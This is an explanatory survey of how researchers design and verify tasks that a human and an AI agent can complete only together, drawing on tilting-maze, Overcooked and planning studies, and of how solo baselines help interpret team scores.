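# Tasks That Neither a Human nor an AI Agent Can Complete Alone: Design and Use in Collaboration Research

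## What an interdependent task is and why researchers build them

An interdependent task is one in which each player's success depends on what the other does. Researchers who study collaboration between people and AI systems often build such tasks by taking something one person could do and dividing it between two players. Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a ball-and-maze game. The players tilt a square tray to roll a ball past a barrier and into a hole near one corner. A person tilts the tray about one axis, and a learning agent, a program that chooses its own actions and improves with practice, tilts it about the other. Each player can move the ball back and forth in only one direction, but the route to the hole needs both, so neither can finish the game alone.

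A single person holding the tray in both hands would have no such trouble. The task requires a partner only because of how the designers divided the controls. They wanted to study how a person and an agent learn to work together, so they needed a game that the two could win only by cooperating.

### What a team score can hide

Counting what a human-AI team gets done can be a misleading way to judge it. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using a two-player version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. In many of the game's kitchens, one cook can do all of this while the other stands still. The cooks can also save steps by passing onions to each other across a counter. The two strategies can earn similar scores, even though only the second involves working together.

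A human partner makes the problem worse, because a capable person who sees that the agent is idle may do its share. The team can then get a respectable total, but that total largely reflects the person's work rather than the agent's cooperative skill.

The same weakness affects how agents learn. Biswas and colleagues point to the "shadowed equilibrium" problem, in which agents that learn by trial and error often settle on solo strategies when a task has several workable ones, because they rarely find the joint strategies while exploring. For example, passing an onion helps only if a partner picks it up, and an agent that never met such a partner in training has had no chance to learn what it means when a person leaves an onion on the counter.

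If neither player can finish a task alone, a team's success shows that both players contributed something. This is a modest inference, but a high score in an open kitchen does not support it, because one player could have done all the work while the other stayed idle.

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) also argue that a model's failure in a team is not evidence of poor teamwork if the model cannot solve the task alone with all the facts. They therefore score each model only on tasks that it solves alone with full information. An interdependent task can still meet this requirement, because a player working alone should fail with only its own share of the controls or facts but succeed with everyone's.

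Wu and colleagues also note that a team's result, good or bad, does not show who was responsible for it. For example, a model can do its own part well but fail to help a struggling teammate, and the result will show only that the team failed.

### Required and optional cooperation

Biswas and colleagues use a distinction between required and optional cooperation that Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati drew in 2016. Cooperation is required when the team can solve the task but no single member can. It is optional when one member could finish the task alone, though two might do it faster or better.

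Overcooked has some kitchens that require cooperation and others where it is optional. In the layout called Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, and neither side has everything needed to make a soup. In Counter Circuit, either cook can walk to every onion, pot and plate. Cooperation is also optional in Blocks World for Teams, a research game in which players search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, call cooperation in this game "opportunistic". A lone player could probably fetch all the blocks, just more slowly.

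A task can be interdependent without requiring cooperation. Two cooks in a narrow corridor can block each other's way, so each one's success depends on where the other stands, even though either could cook the soup alone. The labels describe the task, so two people may still cooperate well in an open kitchen even though the task doesn't require it.

### The game in formal terms

Most of the research describes these tasks as two-player cooperative Markov games. Biswas and colleagues write such a game as a tuple, ⟨S, A, T, R⟩, in which:

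- S is the set of states. A state describes the situation at one moment. On the tray, it covers where the ball is, how fast it is rolling, the angle of the tray about each axis and how quickly each angle is changing.
- A = A₁ × A₂ is the set of joint actions, each made of one action from player 1's options and one from player 2's.
- T: S × A₁ × A₂ → S is the transition function. It takes the present state and both players' actions and returns the next state.
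- R: S × A₁ × A₂ → ℝ is the reward function. It takes the same inputs and returns a number, and because the game is cooperative both players receive the same number. This is the shared reward.

In words, both players act at once, their two actions together produce the next situation, and both get the same payoff. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for drawing the starting state and a limit on the number of steps. Its transition function gives probabilities over next states, which allows for chance.

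A policy, usually written π, is a rule that says which action a player takes in each situation. The standard measure of how well two policies do together is their expected return:

J(π₁, π₂) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, a₁ₜ, a₂ₜ) ]

The formula adds up the shared reward over all the steps t and averages over any randomness in the game. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. J takes two policies as inputs, so a policy has a score only with a given partner.

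Not every cooperative Markov game is an interdependent task. If two cooks work in two sealed kitchens and the reward is the total number of soups, the game fits the definition, but neither cook's choices affect how many soups the other can produce. The designer has to create the interdependence through T and R.

The definition also assumes that both players can see the whole state. When they cannot, researchers use an extension called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each player receives only its own observations and must choose actions based on what it has seen and done so far.

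### Where an agent's policy comes from

Agents in this literature are usually trained by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over the long run. In a two-player game, it needs a partner to train with. The easiest partner to provide is a copy of itself, which is called self-play.

Players trained through self-play can learn conventions, like driving on the left, that fail with partners who learned different ones. This well-known drawback is easy to see in a small foraging game that Zhang and colleagues use. Two players move on a grid with two goal squares, A and B, and earn a reward only if both reach the same square and stay there. Suppose that one training run produces a pair who always go to A, and a second produces a pair who always go to B. Each pair plays perfectly, but if one player from each is matched with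 the other, they walk to different squares and earn nothing, although neither has made a mistake by the standards of its own training.

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to measure this, which is to compare a self-play score with a cross-play score. The self-play score is the return of two players who trained together. For the cross-play score, the experimenter swaps partners between two such pairs and averages the returns of the two mixed teams. In the foraging example, if a successful game is worth 1, self-play scores 1 and cross-play scores 0. A wide gap between the scores shows that the players rely on conventions that strangers do not share.

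An agent that watches where its partner goes and follows can avoid this trouble with either of the stubborn players above, but if its partner is also a follower, both might wait forever. Zero-shot cooperation is hard because which policy is good depends on the partner. The term means working with a partner never met in training, as an agent used by the public will do with nearly every human. Many researchers call this "zero-shot coordination," though Wolski and colleagues use that phrase more narrowly, for cases in which separate groups train their agents independently after agreeing only on the learning method.

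In Shafti and colleagues' tray game, by contrast, the agent starts with little or no knowledge of the task and learns while playing with a particular person, who is also improving. Such learning by both partners is known as co-learning.

### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence

The distinction between required and optional cooperation concerns whether a player needs a partner. Much earlier, in *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James D. Thompson classified dependence by its form, identifying three ways the parts of an organization such as a firm or a hospital rely on one another. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, restate his three types in terms of how work flows.

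In pooled interdependence, no work passes between the units. Each makes its own contribution, and the organisation adds them up. Call centre staff work this way, with each person answering separate calls that count towards the centre's total. The two cooks in their sealed kitchens also work this way.

In sequential interdependence, which Victor and Blackburn call serial, one unit's output is the next unit's input, and work flows in only one direction. The standard example is an assembly line, where the worker who fits the doors has to wait for the worker who welds the frame.

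In reciprocal interdependence, a unit's output passes through other units and comes back to it as input. For example, a writer sends a draft to an editor, who returns it with changes, and the writer then works from the edited version.

Thompson also distinguished three ways of coordinating, which Kamps and Pólos (1999), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, list in the same order: standardization, plan and mutual adjustment. Common rules are enough for the call centre, while the assembly line needs a schedule. The writer and the editor each have to respond to what the other has just done, and much human-AI research focuses on this kind of adjustment.

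The types run from least to most dependence, but they do not say how much more. Victor and Blackburn quote an awkward question from two earlier critics: "are three pooled interdependencies greater or less than one reciprocal interdependency?" Thompson's scheme has no answer. Their own proposal divides a unit's outcomes into three parts. Reflexive control (RC) is the part that the unit settles by its own action. Fate control (FC) is the part that the other unit settles, whatever the first one does. Behaviour control (BC) is the part that depends on how the two actions fit together. A unit's dependence on the other is then

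(FC² + BC²) / (RC² + FC² + BC²)

which runs from 0 for complete independence to 1 for complete dependence. One of their examples is a credit manager considering an order from a doubtful customer. Approving it would cost the manager 4 points, while agreeing with the sales manager, whichever way that goes, is worth 2. The formula gives 2² / (4² + 2²), or 0.2, so this manager is fairly independent. Victor and Blackburn print 0.33, which is the ratio without the squares.

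The difference between fate control and behaviour control matters more here than the arithmetic. If a partner has fate control over a player, the player needs the partner to act but gains nothing by changing its own behaviour in response. If the partner has behaviour control, the player's best action depends on what the partner does. The foraging game involves only behaviour control, since going to A is right if the partner goes to A and useless otherwise. A player in that game scores 1 on the index, but so does a player who can only wait for its partner to do its job. A player can therefore depend entirely on a partner without needing to adapt to it.

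Later writers added a fourth type, in which every member of a team deals with every other. Asiala and colleagues call it the team model, and Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, call it intensive interdependence. Hughes and Habli also describe task interdependence as one of the things that separate teaming with an AI from simply using a tool. With only two players, the fourth type is hard to tell apart from reciprocal interdependence, because there is nobody else to deal with. Thompson's types suit work that changes hands, such as a draft or a car body, but in the tilting-tray game both players act on the same ball at the same time. The game therefore belongs only loosely at the reciprocal end of the scale.

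### What a designer can split

To make two players depend on each other, a designer usually starts with a task that one well-equipped player could do alone, then withholds something from each player. Designers commonly choose from five things to withhold.

- Control: on the tilting tray, each player commands one axis of rotation.
- Space: in the Forced Coordination kitchen, a counter keeps each cook away from part of the equipment, so that ingredients have to cross from one side to the other.
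- Information: in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), two language-model agents each receive a map of the same maze with half the cells hidden; the two maps together show the whole maze, and the agents must agree on every move.
- Tools: in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test built around customer support, the AI agent can look up the customer's account, but only the customer can switch airplane mode on or off on the phone.
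- Skills: in a search-and-rescue game that Asiala and colleagues describe, a Medic stabilises victims, an Engineer clears rubble, and a Transporter carries victims to safety faster than the others can.

These splits place different demands on the players. Two people who share the controls of a tray must time their movements, but they can both see the ball and may never need to speak. Two agents who each have half a map are under no time pressure, but they cannot make progress unless they talk. A task can also combine splits, as in *τ²-Bench*, where the customer has tools that the agent lacks and can see things on the phone that the agent cannot, so the two must exchange information and coordinate their actions.

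Dividing a task into roles doesn't always make players depend on each other as much as the role titles suggest. In the rescue game, the Medic and one other player must work together to wake a critically injured victim, however skilled either of them is. But once the Medic has stabilised a victim, any of the three players can carry them. The Transporter is faster at this, but the team could do that part of the mission more slowly without the Transporter's help.

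## How to check that one player cannot finish alone

Giving two players different controls or roles does not show that the task needs both of them. If a game has simple, exact rules, a designer can sometimes prove that no single player can win. For most physical games, someone has to test this by trying to win alone.

### A definition from planning research

The distinction between required and optional cooperation comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, pointed out that programs for planning with several agents took the team as given and never asked whether one agent would be enough. They write a planning problem as ⟨V, Φ, I, G⟩, in which:

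- V is the set of variables that describe the world, such as the location of a package.
- Φ is the set of agents, each with its own list of possible actions.
- I is the initial state.
- G is the goal.

A problem is k-agent solvable if some group of k agents from the set Φ can reach the goal without the others. A problem requires cooperation if it is solvable but not 1-agent solvable.

Under this definition, the failure of lone players is evidence of required cooperation only if the team can win, because lone players would also fail at an impossible game. The definition also covers every member of the team. If the person could finish alone but the agent could not, cooperation would be optional, even though the agent would need the person.

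The analysis leaves out goals that mention the agents themselves, such as "both players stand at the exit". In a revised version of the paper, Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2016) explain that such goals trivially require cooperation. The foraging game has a goal of this kind, because it gives a reward only when both players stand on the same square.

There is probably no quick test that works for every problem. Zhang and Kambhampati prove that deciding whether a solvable problem requires cooperation is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

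Their proof starts from the question of whether a single agent can solve a given planning problem, which is already known to be this hard. It then adds a helper to the problem. The helper's only action is to reach the goal at once, and this works only after the first agent has pressed a button. The first agent can press the button from the start, and the button has no other use. The two can always win together, but the helper can never win alone because it cannot press the button. Cooperation is therefore required exactly when the first agent cannot solve the original problem. A fast test for required cooperation would also be a fast way to tell whether any single-agent planning problem has a solution, and no fast way to do that is known.

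This result is about planning problems in general. A computer may still be able to search every possibility in a small kitchen.

### What makes a second agent necessary

Because an exact test is so hard, Zhang and Kambhampati looked for features of a problem that can create the need for a second agent. Often the agents are simply different, and they describe three kinds of difference:

- Variable domains: a variable can take different values for different agents. A truck confined to one city can never be located in another.
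- Variables: one agent has a variable that another lacks. A planetary rover without a camera has no variable for being equipped to take images.
- Capabilities: one agent has actions that another lacks. A plane can fly and a truck cannot.

Suppose a package has to go from one city to an address away from the airport in another city. The plane can reach only airports and the truck cannot fly, so the job needs both. If the package only has to cross town, the truck can deliver it alone, even though the two vehicles still have different abilities.

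To test whether such differences explain the need for a team, Zhang and Kambhampati imagine a "super agent" that combines the abilities of all the others. In the delivery problem, this would be a truck that can fly. It could deliver the package alone, so the original problem required two agents only because the abilities were divided between them.

A super agent cannot solve every problem, though. Suppose two packages are at point a, one bound for b and the other for c, and the roads from a to b and from a to c are both one-way. Two trucks are also at a, one running on petrol and the other on diesel. The job needs both trucks, because whichever one drives to b cannot come back for the other package. The difference in fuel doesn't matter, since a super truck that could burn either fuel would be unable to come back too.

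The one-way roads would create the same problem for two identical trucks. They are an example of what Zhang and Kambhampati call an untraversable state space, in which an agent cannot move freely from one situation to another. The 2016 version gives another example, a robot that has every skill it needs but not enough battery power to finish.

The other reason identical agents can need each other is a causal loop. Two burglars are in room 1 with a diamond and want to move it to room 2. Taking the diamond locks the door between the rooms, and the switch that unlocks it is in room 2. A lone burglar who takes the diamond is trapped, because the burglar would have to get through the locked door to reach the switch. Two burglars can succeed if one goes into room 2 first and flips the switch after the other has taken the diamond. They never have to act at the same moment, so a task can require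 cooperation without any joint action.

Zhang and Kambhampati prove that if a solvable problem has identical agents and neither an untraversable state space nor a causal loop, any one of the agents can solve it alone. A problem with one of these features may still be solvable by one agent. For example, a one-way road makes no difference if no package has to travel along it. The theorem can therefore rule out the need for cooperation in some tasks, but it cannot prove that a task requires it.

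Such a check is still useful for catching mistakes. Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati found that most kinds of problem in a 2015 competition for multi-agent planning programs needed several agents only for efficiency.

### Proving it for a particular game

The theory assumes that agents take instantaneous actions one after another. In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) needed a test for a game in which agents move at the same time and must all reach an exit. The game takes place on a grid crossed by coloured lasers. A laser kills any agent that enters it, except one of the same colour, which blocks the beam so that others can pass.

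For a game in which players can block lasers for their teammates, one method translates the rules of a layout into a logical formula that covers every possible run up to a chosen number of steps. A solver program then searches for a winning run in which nobody blocks a laser for a teammate. If it finds one, cooperation is optional in that layout. If no such run exists and the layout is winnable, every win within that number of steps requires cooperation. The proof does not extend to longer games, which might allow a slower route that needs no help.

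Programs that generate game layouts at random rarely make this check. According to Molinghen and colleagues, some generators of Overcooked kitchens accept a layout as soon as they find a joint solution. These generators would therefore accept a kitchen that one cook could run alone.

Whether winning required cooperation had a large effect on learning. Molinghen and colleagues trained agents with five learning algorithms and tested them on new layouts. Where a team could win without cooperating, training on 500 layouts instead of one raised the average share of agents reaching an exit from 31% to 81%, and the whole team succeeded in up to 79% of games. Where winning required cooperation, the share reaching an exit was at most 29%, and whole teams succeeded in no more than 0.4% of games. Agents can evidently earn a good deal of partial credit without cooperating, so a designer checking whether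 one player can finish alone should count only complete wins.

Another option is to write the need for two players into the rules. *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simulated household agents that find and move objects. If one agent tries to lift an object that needs two, the simulator blocks the attempt. Each of the 74 cooperative tasks also has an ordinary version with the same rooms, starting positions and goals, in which either agent can lift everything. If a team does worse on the cooperative version, the lifting rule is the likely reason, because nothing else has changed.

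### Testing the task with players

These methods are hard to apply to a ball rolling on a tray. Both players act continuously, and small delays and errors can make the same plan succeed in one game and fail in the next. For this task, it is more useful to ask how often a lone player wins than whether a winning plan exists.

Designers of physical tasks sometimes rely on reasoning alone to show that one player cannot finish. Shafti and colleagues report games between two people on their tray, but none with one axis locked. Their argument that one axis is not enough is plausible, but it may have overlooked the barrier's diagonal walls. A ball pushed against a slanted wall slides along it, so tilting the tray on one axis might sometimes move the ball in both dimensions. This may never be enough to reach the hole, but a few dozen games with the other axis locked would provide much better evidence.

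A full check has four parts. The first three measure the solo baseline, which is one player's score when the partner is absent, passive or acting at random. The designer should run these three for each player.

1. **Absent partner.** Remove the partner, or lock its controls in a neutral position. This is the closest match to Zhang and Kambhampati's definition. If either player can win, cooperation is optional.
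2. **Passive partner.** Put the partner back, but have it do nothing or hold one constant input. If a player wins now but could not before, the partner only has to be there. For example, it might start the game standing on a plate that holds a door open. A passive partner can also make things worse, like a cook who stands still in a narrow corridor.
3. **Random partner.** Have the partner choose its actions at random. Wins in this condition show that somebody has to operate the other controls, but not necessarily with any skill.
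4. **One player with everything.** Give one player all the controls and information. This is the full-control baseline. If this player also loses, the task may simply be too hard, and the earlier failures reveal little about cooperation.

The player in the last test resembles the super agent but may need to control more than one body. In the diamond problem, one player would have to control both burglars.

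### A worked example

Suppose a designer builds a two-axis ball game with a 40-second time limit and runs 50 games in each condition. The numbers are invented.

| Players | Wins in 50 games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person, with the agent's axis locked level | 0 | 0% |
| Agent, with the person's axis locked level | 0 | 0% |
| Person, with the agent's axis held at a slight tilt | 2 | 4% |
| Agent, with the person's axis held at a slight tilt | 1 | 2% |
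| Person, with the agent's axis moving at random | 9 | 18% |
| Agent, with the person's axis moving at random | 3 | 6% |
| Person and trained agent | 31 | 62% |
| One person controlling both axes | 44 | 88% |

One person controlling both axes wins 88% of the time, so the game is winnable. With one axis locked level, nobody wins in 50 games. This is good evidence that the game requires cooperation, but it is not proof. A lone player with a true win rate of 6% would still have about a 5% chance of losing all 50. To rule out a win rate above 1% with the same confidence, the designer would need about 300 games without a win.

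The person wins 18% of games with a random partner and 62% with the trained agent, so the agent should get credit only for the gain of 44 percentage points. The collaboration gap is the full-control baseline minus the team's score, 88 − 62 = 26 percentage points, which is how much the pair loses by sharing the game.

### Using the baselines to interpret team scores

A low team score can have causes other than poor teamwork. *The Collaboration Gap* separates two of them by measuring the full-control baseline twice. A single language model solves mazes first with a complete map and then with two half-maps. If it does worse with the half-maps, it has trouble combining them, since it has no partner to misunderstand. The experimenters then give one half-map each to two copies of the model, so any further drop comes from having to work together. About a third of the models did significantly worse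 when combining the half-maps alone, and nearly all did worse when they had to collaborate.

A fair comparison must also keep the amount of work the same. In *CooperBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write software, cooperating agents do much worse than one agent with the same total workload.

Solo scores can also change how researchers interpret a partner's behaviour. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four language models alone on 50 small mazes each. Three solved nearly all of them, while the fourth, Command R, solved 22%. Each model then played a shared game with a person. Both had a character in the maze, and either character could win by reaching the target. On every turn, the model either moved its own character or gave the move to the person. Four of the researchers played the human part.

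Command R gave away 60–65% of its moves, whichever character was closer to the target. The other three models gave the person the first move about 80% of the time when the person had the shorter route, and almost never otherwise. Command R's solo score suggests that it gave moves away because it could not do the job itself, though it might have looked like a willing collaborator from the overall rates alone.

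### How one player can win a game built for two

A player can win by luck without a competent partner. *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (Tjomsland, Shafti and Faisal, 2019) describes an early version of the tilting-tray experiment. The first human-robot team reached the target in its first test, while the agent was still acting completely at random. This does not show that controlling one axis is enough, because the random agent was still moving the other.

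Luck can also distort later results, because the agent learns from the games it plays. In *Enhancing Team Performance with Transfer Learning during Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Learning* (Tsitos and Dagioglou, 2022), a person and an agent steered a robot arm towards a target, each controlling one direction. In the group whose agents started from scratch, one team happened to win three of its first ten games. It won 25 of its first 40, while the next best team in that group won five. The researchers excluded it from the analysis as an outlier.

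A longer time limit makes a lucky win more likely. Suppose a person playing beside a random partner has a 5% chance of winning in any ten-second stretch. The chance of winning within 40 seconds is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With a limit of five minutes, it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, so the person can usually win the longer game without a capable partner. Designers should run the baselines with the same time limit as the main experiment, and run them again if they change the limit.

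The check should also include the most experienced player available. A skilled player might win alone even if beginners cannot, and the formal definition depends on whether any winning plan exists. In Tsitos and Dagioglou's task, an expert with about ten hours of practice won five games when paired with a random agent.

Ordinary participants also improve during a session. Tsitos and Dagioglou had each participant practise alone on their own axis, and everyone reached the target at least twice in seven tries, which showed that they could work the controls. The participants then played ten games with a random agent before training began. Repeating those ten games at the end would show how much the participants had improved at winning without a skilled partner.

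## Splitting control: a tilting maze with one axis per player

Shafti and colleagues' tray game divides the controls between the players and leaves almost everything else shared. This simplicity makes it a good example of how split control works and how hard its results can be to interpret.

### The tray and its controls

The tray is 50 cm across and sits on the end of an industrial robot arm. The ball is 6 cm wide. Two walls run along a diagonal of the tray with a 9 cm opening between them, so a centered ball has 1.5 cm to spare on each side.

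The person never touches this tray. They hold a smaller one, and a motion-capture system measures its tilt. The robot copies the tilt about one axis and ignores the rest. It does this by proportional control, a standard method in which the correction grows with the error:

ω = K (θ_person − θ_tray)

Here θ_person is the angle of the hand-held tray about the person's axis, θ_tray is the angle of the robot's tray about the same axis, K is a fixed number called the gain, and ω is the speed at which the robot turns its tray. If K is 2 per second and the hand-held tray is 10 degrees ahead, the robot turns its tray at 20 degrees per second and slows as the gap closes.

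The agent controls the other axis with a single number. In the earlier version of the set-up, Tjomsland and colleagues let this number range from −1 to 1 and converted it into a speed of rotation. The agent therefore has to learn when to stop turning, whereas the person chooses an angle and the robot moves toward it.

The game runs in frames of 200 milliseconds, so the agent makes five decisions a second, or 200 in a full 40-second game. Up to 300 milliseconds can pass before a command takes effect. A ball rolling at 20 cm per second covers 6 cm in that time, twice the total clearance in the opening, so a player who waits until the ball is in front of the opening will probably act too late.

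Tjomsland and colleagues saw some benefit in the delay. Adults already know how a ball rolls on a tray in their hands, which would give them a head start over the agent. With a remote, delayed tray, the person, like the agent, has to learn how the system responds.

### Coordinating through a shared object

In each frame, the agent receives the game state as eight numbers, four for the ball and four for the tray. It gets no direct information about the person, such as their face, voice or gaze, and learns about its partner only from how the tray and ball move. This is implicit coordination, in which partners adjust to each other through the effects of their actions rather than through messages.

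Each player controls one axis, so the tray's tilt about that axis shows what that player is doing. The reasons for a move are harder to infer. If the person holds the tray level as the ball nears the opening, they may be waiting for the agent to line it up, or they may have reacted late. The eight numbers could be the same in both cases.

To the agent, the person is in effect part of the physics. Call the person player 1 and the agent player 2. If the agent takes action a₂ in state s, the probability that the next state is s′ is

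P(s′ | s, a₂) = Σ π₁(a₁ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

The sum runs over every action a₁ the person might take, weighted by how likely this person is to take it. (Tilt is continuous, so strictly the sum should be an integral.) The agent can learn how the tray tends to behave with this person at the other control, without learning the two factors on the right separately.

The person's policy, π₁, changes with practice, so an agent that learns from stored games learns partly from how the person used to play. Koutrintzes, Spatharis and Dagioglou, in *Human-Aware Design for Transferring Knowledge During Human-AI Co-Learning*, met this problem in a virtual copy of the tray game, which the person plays with arrow keys. They found that a very large store of past games could hurt performance because it included outdated experience, so they kept only the most recent 3,500 steps.

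People can also coordinate through a shared object, but how well they do so depends on how control is split between them. *Let's Move It Together* (Wahn, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which two people jointly controlled an object. It uses the term "distributed control" for arrangements like the tray's, where each partner has a different, fixed set of possible actions.

In one of these experiments, by Knoblich and Jordan, one person had a key that accelerated a cursor to the left and the other had a key that accelerated it to the right. At first, pairs did worse than individuals who worked both keys. They improved only if each person heard a tone when the other pressed a key, as well as seeing the cursor move.

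In a later experiment by Wahn's group, one person controlled the cursor's horizontal movement and the other its vertical movement. Even without tones, these pairs beat individuals at the final stage, placing the cursor on its target, but not at the earlier stage of steering towards it. Wahn and colleagues suggest that a split across two dimensions needs less coordination because one partner's action doesn't directly oppose the other's. By that reasoning, the tray has one of the easier splits, although a rolling ball and a narrow gap may make its two axes depend on each other in ways that an open screen does not.

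Recent evidence suggests that some of this adjustment happens before people have time to think. In *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions*, Sullivan, Buggeln and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people move a cursor that stayed midway between their two hands. Each person had their own target, which was either narrow enough that a sideways error would cause a miss or wide enough that it would not. On some trials the cursor jumped 3 cm sideways, and the experimenters measured how hard each person pushed back between 180 and 230 milliseconds later, which is too soon for a deliberate response. In two experiments with 48 people each, these early corrections reflected the partner's needs as well as the person's own.

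The people in that study could see their partner's cursor and target, so they knew what the partner needed. A person at the tray knows where the ball should go, but not which route the agent has learned to take. The tray's delay would also make a very fast correction less effective.

*Enabling Embodied Human-Robot Co-Learning* (Van Zoelen, Veldman-Loopik and colleagues, 2024) lists five requirements for a person and a robot to learn together in a physical task. One is transparency, meaning both can observe and understand each other's state and actions. The tray lets partners observe each other well but understand each other much less well. The limited understanding is partly deliberate, since Shafti and colleagues wanted to study how partners adapt through movement alone, which would have been harder to isolate if the partners could agree on a plan by speaking.

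### Seven novices and their agents

In the main experiment, seven people who were new to the game each trained with their own agent, which had received only light pre-training. Each pair played 80 games of up to 40 seconds, or at most 53 minutes in total. Tsitos and Dagioglou estimate from the reported success rates that actual play time was about 36 minutes. Afterwards, each person played test games with their own agent and with four agents that other people had trained.

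By the end, some pairs scored well with the agent the player had trained, while others seemed hardly to have learned the game. Differences in players' skill at tilting trays don't fully explain this, because some low-scoring players did better when tested with an agent that someone else had trained. Their own agents had evidently kept them from winning as often as they could.

This was useful to know because a rising team score doesn't show whether the person or the agent has improved. Tjomsland and colleagues had already named this as a limitation of their ten-person pilot on an earlier version of the tray. Swapping the agents partly solves the problem. If a person's score jumps with a different agent, the difference must come largely from the agent, unless the person has also had more practice by then.

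Poor play may still explain a poor agent, because a partner who rarely gets the ball near the hole gives the agent few successes to learn from. Tsitos and Dagioglou's robot-arm game gives this explanation some support. Their expert trained an agent from scratch and won all ten games in every later test batch. Novices who trained the same kind of agent averaged fewer than two wins in ten, even at the end. Since the learning method was the same, the difference must have come from the person.

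The result also limits what "co-learning" can mean here. In a strong pair, the person and the agent may have adapted to each other's habits, or a capable person may have produced a capable agent that would suit almost anyone. The second explanation fits better, at least for the weak players who did better with a borrowed agent than with the one they had practised with for 80 games.

### Comparing what the agents learned

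Shafti and colleagues also compared the agents directly by sampling 1,265,625 actions from each agent's policy and calculating how strongly different agents' actions correlated. The correlation is high if two agents usually tilt the same way in the same situation, and low or negative if they often tilt in opposite directions.

Shafti and colleagues related a person's success with an unfamiliar agent to the similarity between that agent and the person's own. Each agent had learned to control one axis while the person who trained it controlled the other, so they reasoned that its policy should partly reflect how that person plays. If Anna does well with her own agent and Ben's agent has a similar policy, Anna should do well with Ben's agent too.

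The idea is attractive because researchers could predict which partners will suit a person without making them try every one, but it works best for strong players. A weak player's agent may be bad simply because it had few successes to learn from, so it may reveal little about how that person plays. Such a player should probably avoid an agent that closely resembles their own.

A second problem with the correlation is that it weights all the sampled situations equally, though some come up far more often in games than others. Two agents could agree about a ball resting in a far corner, where the choice hardly matters, and disagree about a ball entering the gap. Weighting each situation by how often it comes up in real games would give a better measure of whether two agents play alike.

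The large number of sampled actions also describes each agent's policy in great detail but adds no information about people, and there were only seven participants. If each participant played with four borrowed agents, there were 28 pairings, which are not independent because the same people and agents recur. A relationship between similarity and success in such a small set is promising, but confirming it would require a much larger group.

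### How strong the evidence is

Small samples are normal in this kind of work because each participant has to spend about an hour with a physical robot. Van Zoelen and colleagues tested their own co-learning task with six people, and only three of the pairs met all five of their requirements. In groups this small, one or two unusual participants can change the result.

The wide differences between Shafti and colleagues' participants may also be partly due to the tray. Tsitos and Dagioglou saw less variation within each of their two groups, and they offer two reasons. Their players pressed keys to choose among three actions, which takes less motor skill than tilting a tray by hand. Their agents also started with no training, so nearly all the novices who had no expert's help stayed at a low level. An agent with some early ability could have helped the better players improve further, widening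 the gap between people.

Shafti and colleagues claim that neither player can win alone, but they report no games with a passive or random partner to support this. Later versions of the task provide some of this evidence. *Accelerating Human-Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Lygerakis, Dagioglou and Karkaletsis, 2021) uses a keyboard version of the tray game and starts each run with ten test games alongside a random agent. Only two people took part, but the test games give every learning curve a baseline for judging later gains.

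Koutrintzes and colleagues' virtual tray comes closer to a direct check because it keeps the barrier. Its gate is 1.4 times as wide as the ball, compared with 1.5 times on the real tray. Two experts, each with at least 100 hours of play, trained new agents on it. In the only run with wins available for each block, the expert and an untrained agent lost all five of their first test games. By the fourth block, they won all five. Since even an expert could not win those early games, controlling one axis probably isn't enough to win, though five losses are weak evidence.

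The same study tested whether the game needs a person. Two new agents, each controlling one axis, failed to learn the game. Koutrintzes and colleagues then paired a new agent with a frozen copy of one that an expert had trained, and this team also did badly. In one run, it won three games in one block of five games and none in the other six blocks.

They take this as a sign of how much the human expert matters. A narrower possible explanation is that the trained agent had learned its half of the game beside a skilled person who could cover for its mistakes, which a beginner on the other axis could not do. The experiment therefore shows that this learning method worked poorly without a person, but not that two agents could never learn to share control of the tray.

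### Splitting axes to lighten the load

Researchers in assistive robotics also divide movement by axis, but they do it so that one person can control a whole robot arm. The arm moves in three dimensions, while a person with limited movement may be able to give only one or two reliable signals. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), early systems often had the user control one part of the movement at a time by switching between modes, such as one for moving the base of the arm and another for rotating the wrist.

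Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Multiple-Model Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the user one axis and leave the others to the robot. Their system is for a rehabilitation arm that helps a patient reach out and press a button. The patient gives a two-way command along the main direction of reach, and the robot corrects the arm's position in the other two directions. Each step of the arm is

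Δx = (u · δx, sgn(e_y) · δy, sgn(e_z) · δz)

The patient supplies only u, which is +1 for one direction and −1 for the other. The terms e_y and e_z are the remaining distances to the target on the robot's two axes, and sgn takes their sign, so the robot always steps towards the target. The δ terms are step sizes, and the robot chooses a small or large step on all three axes, including the patient's.

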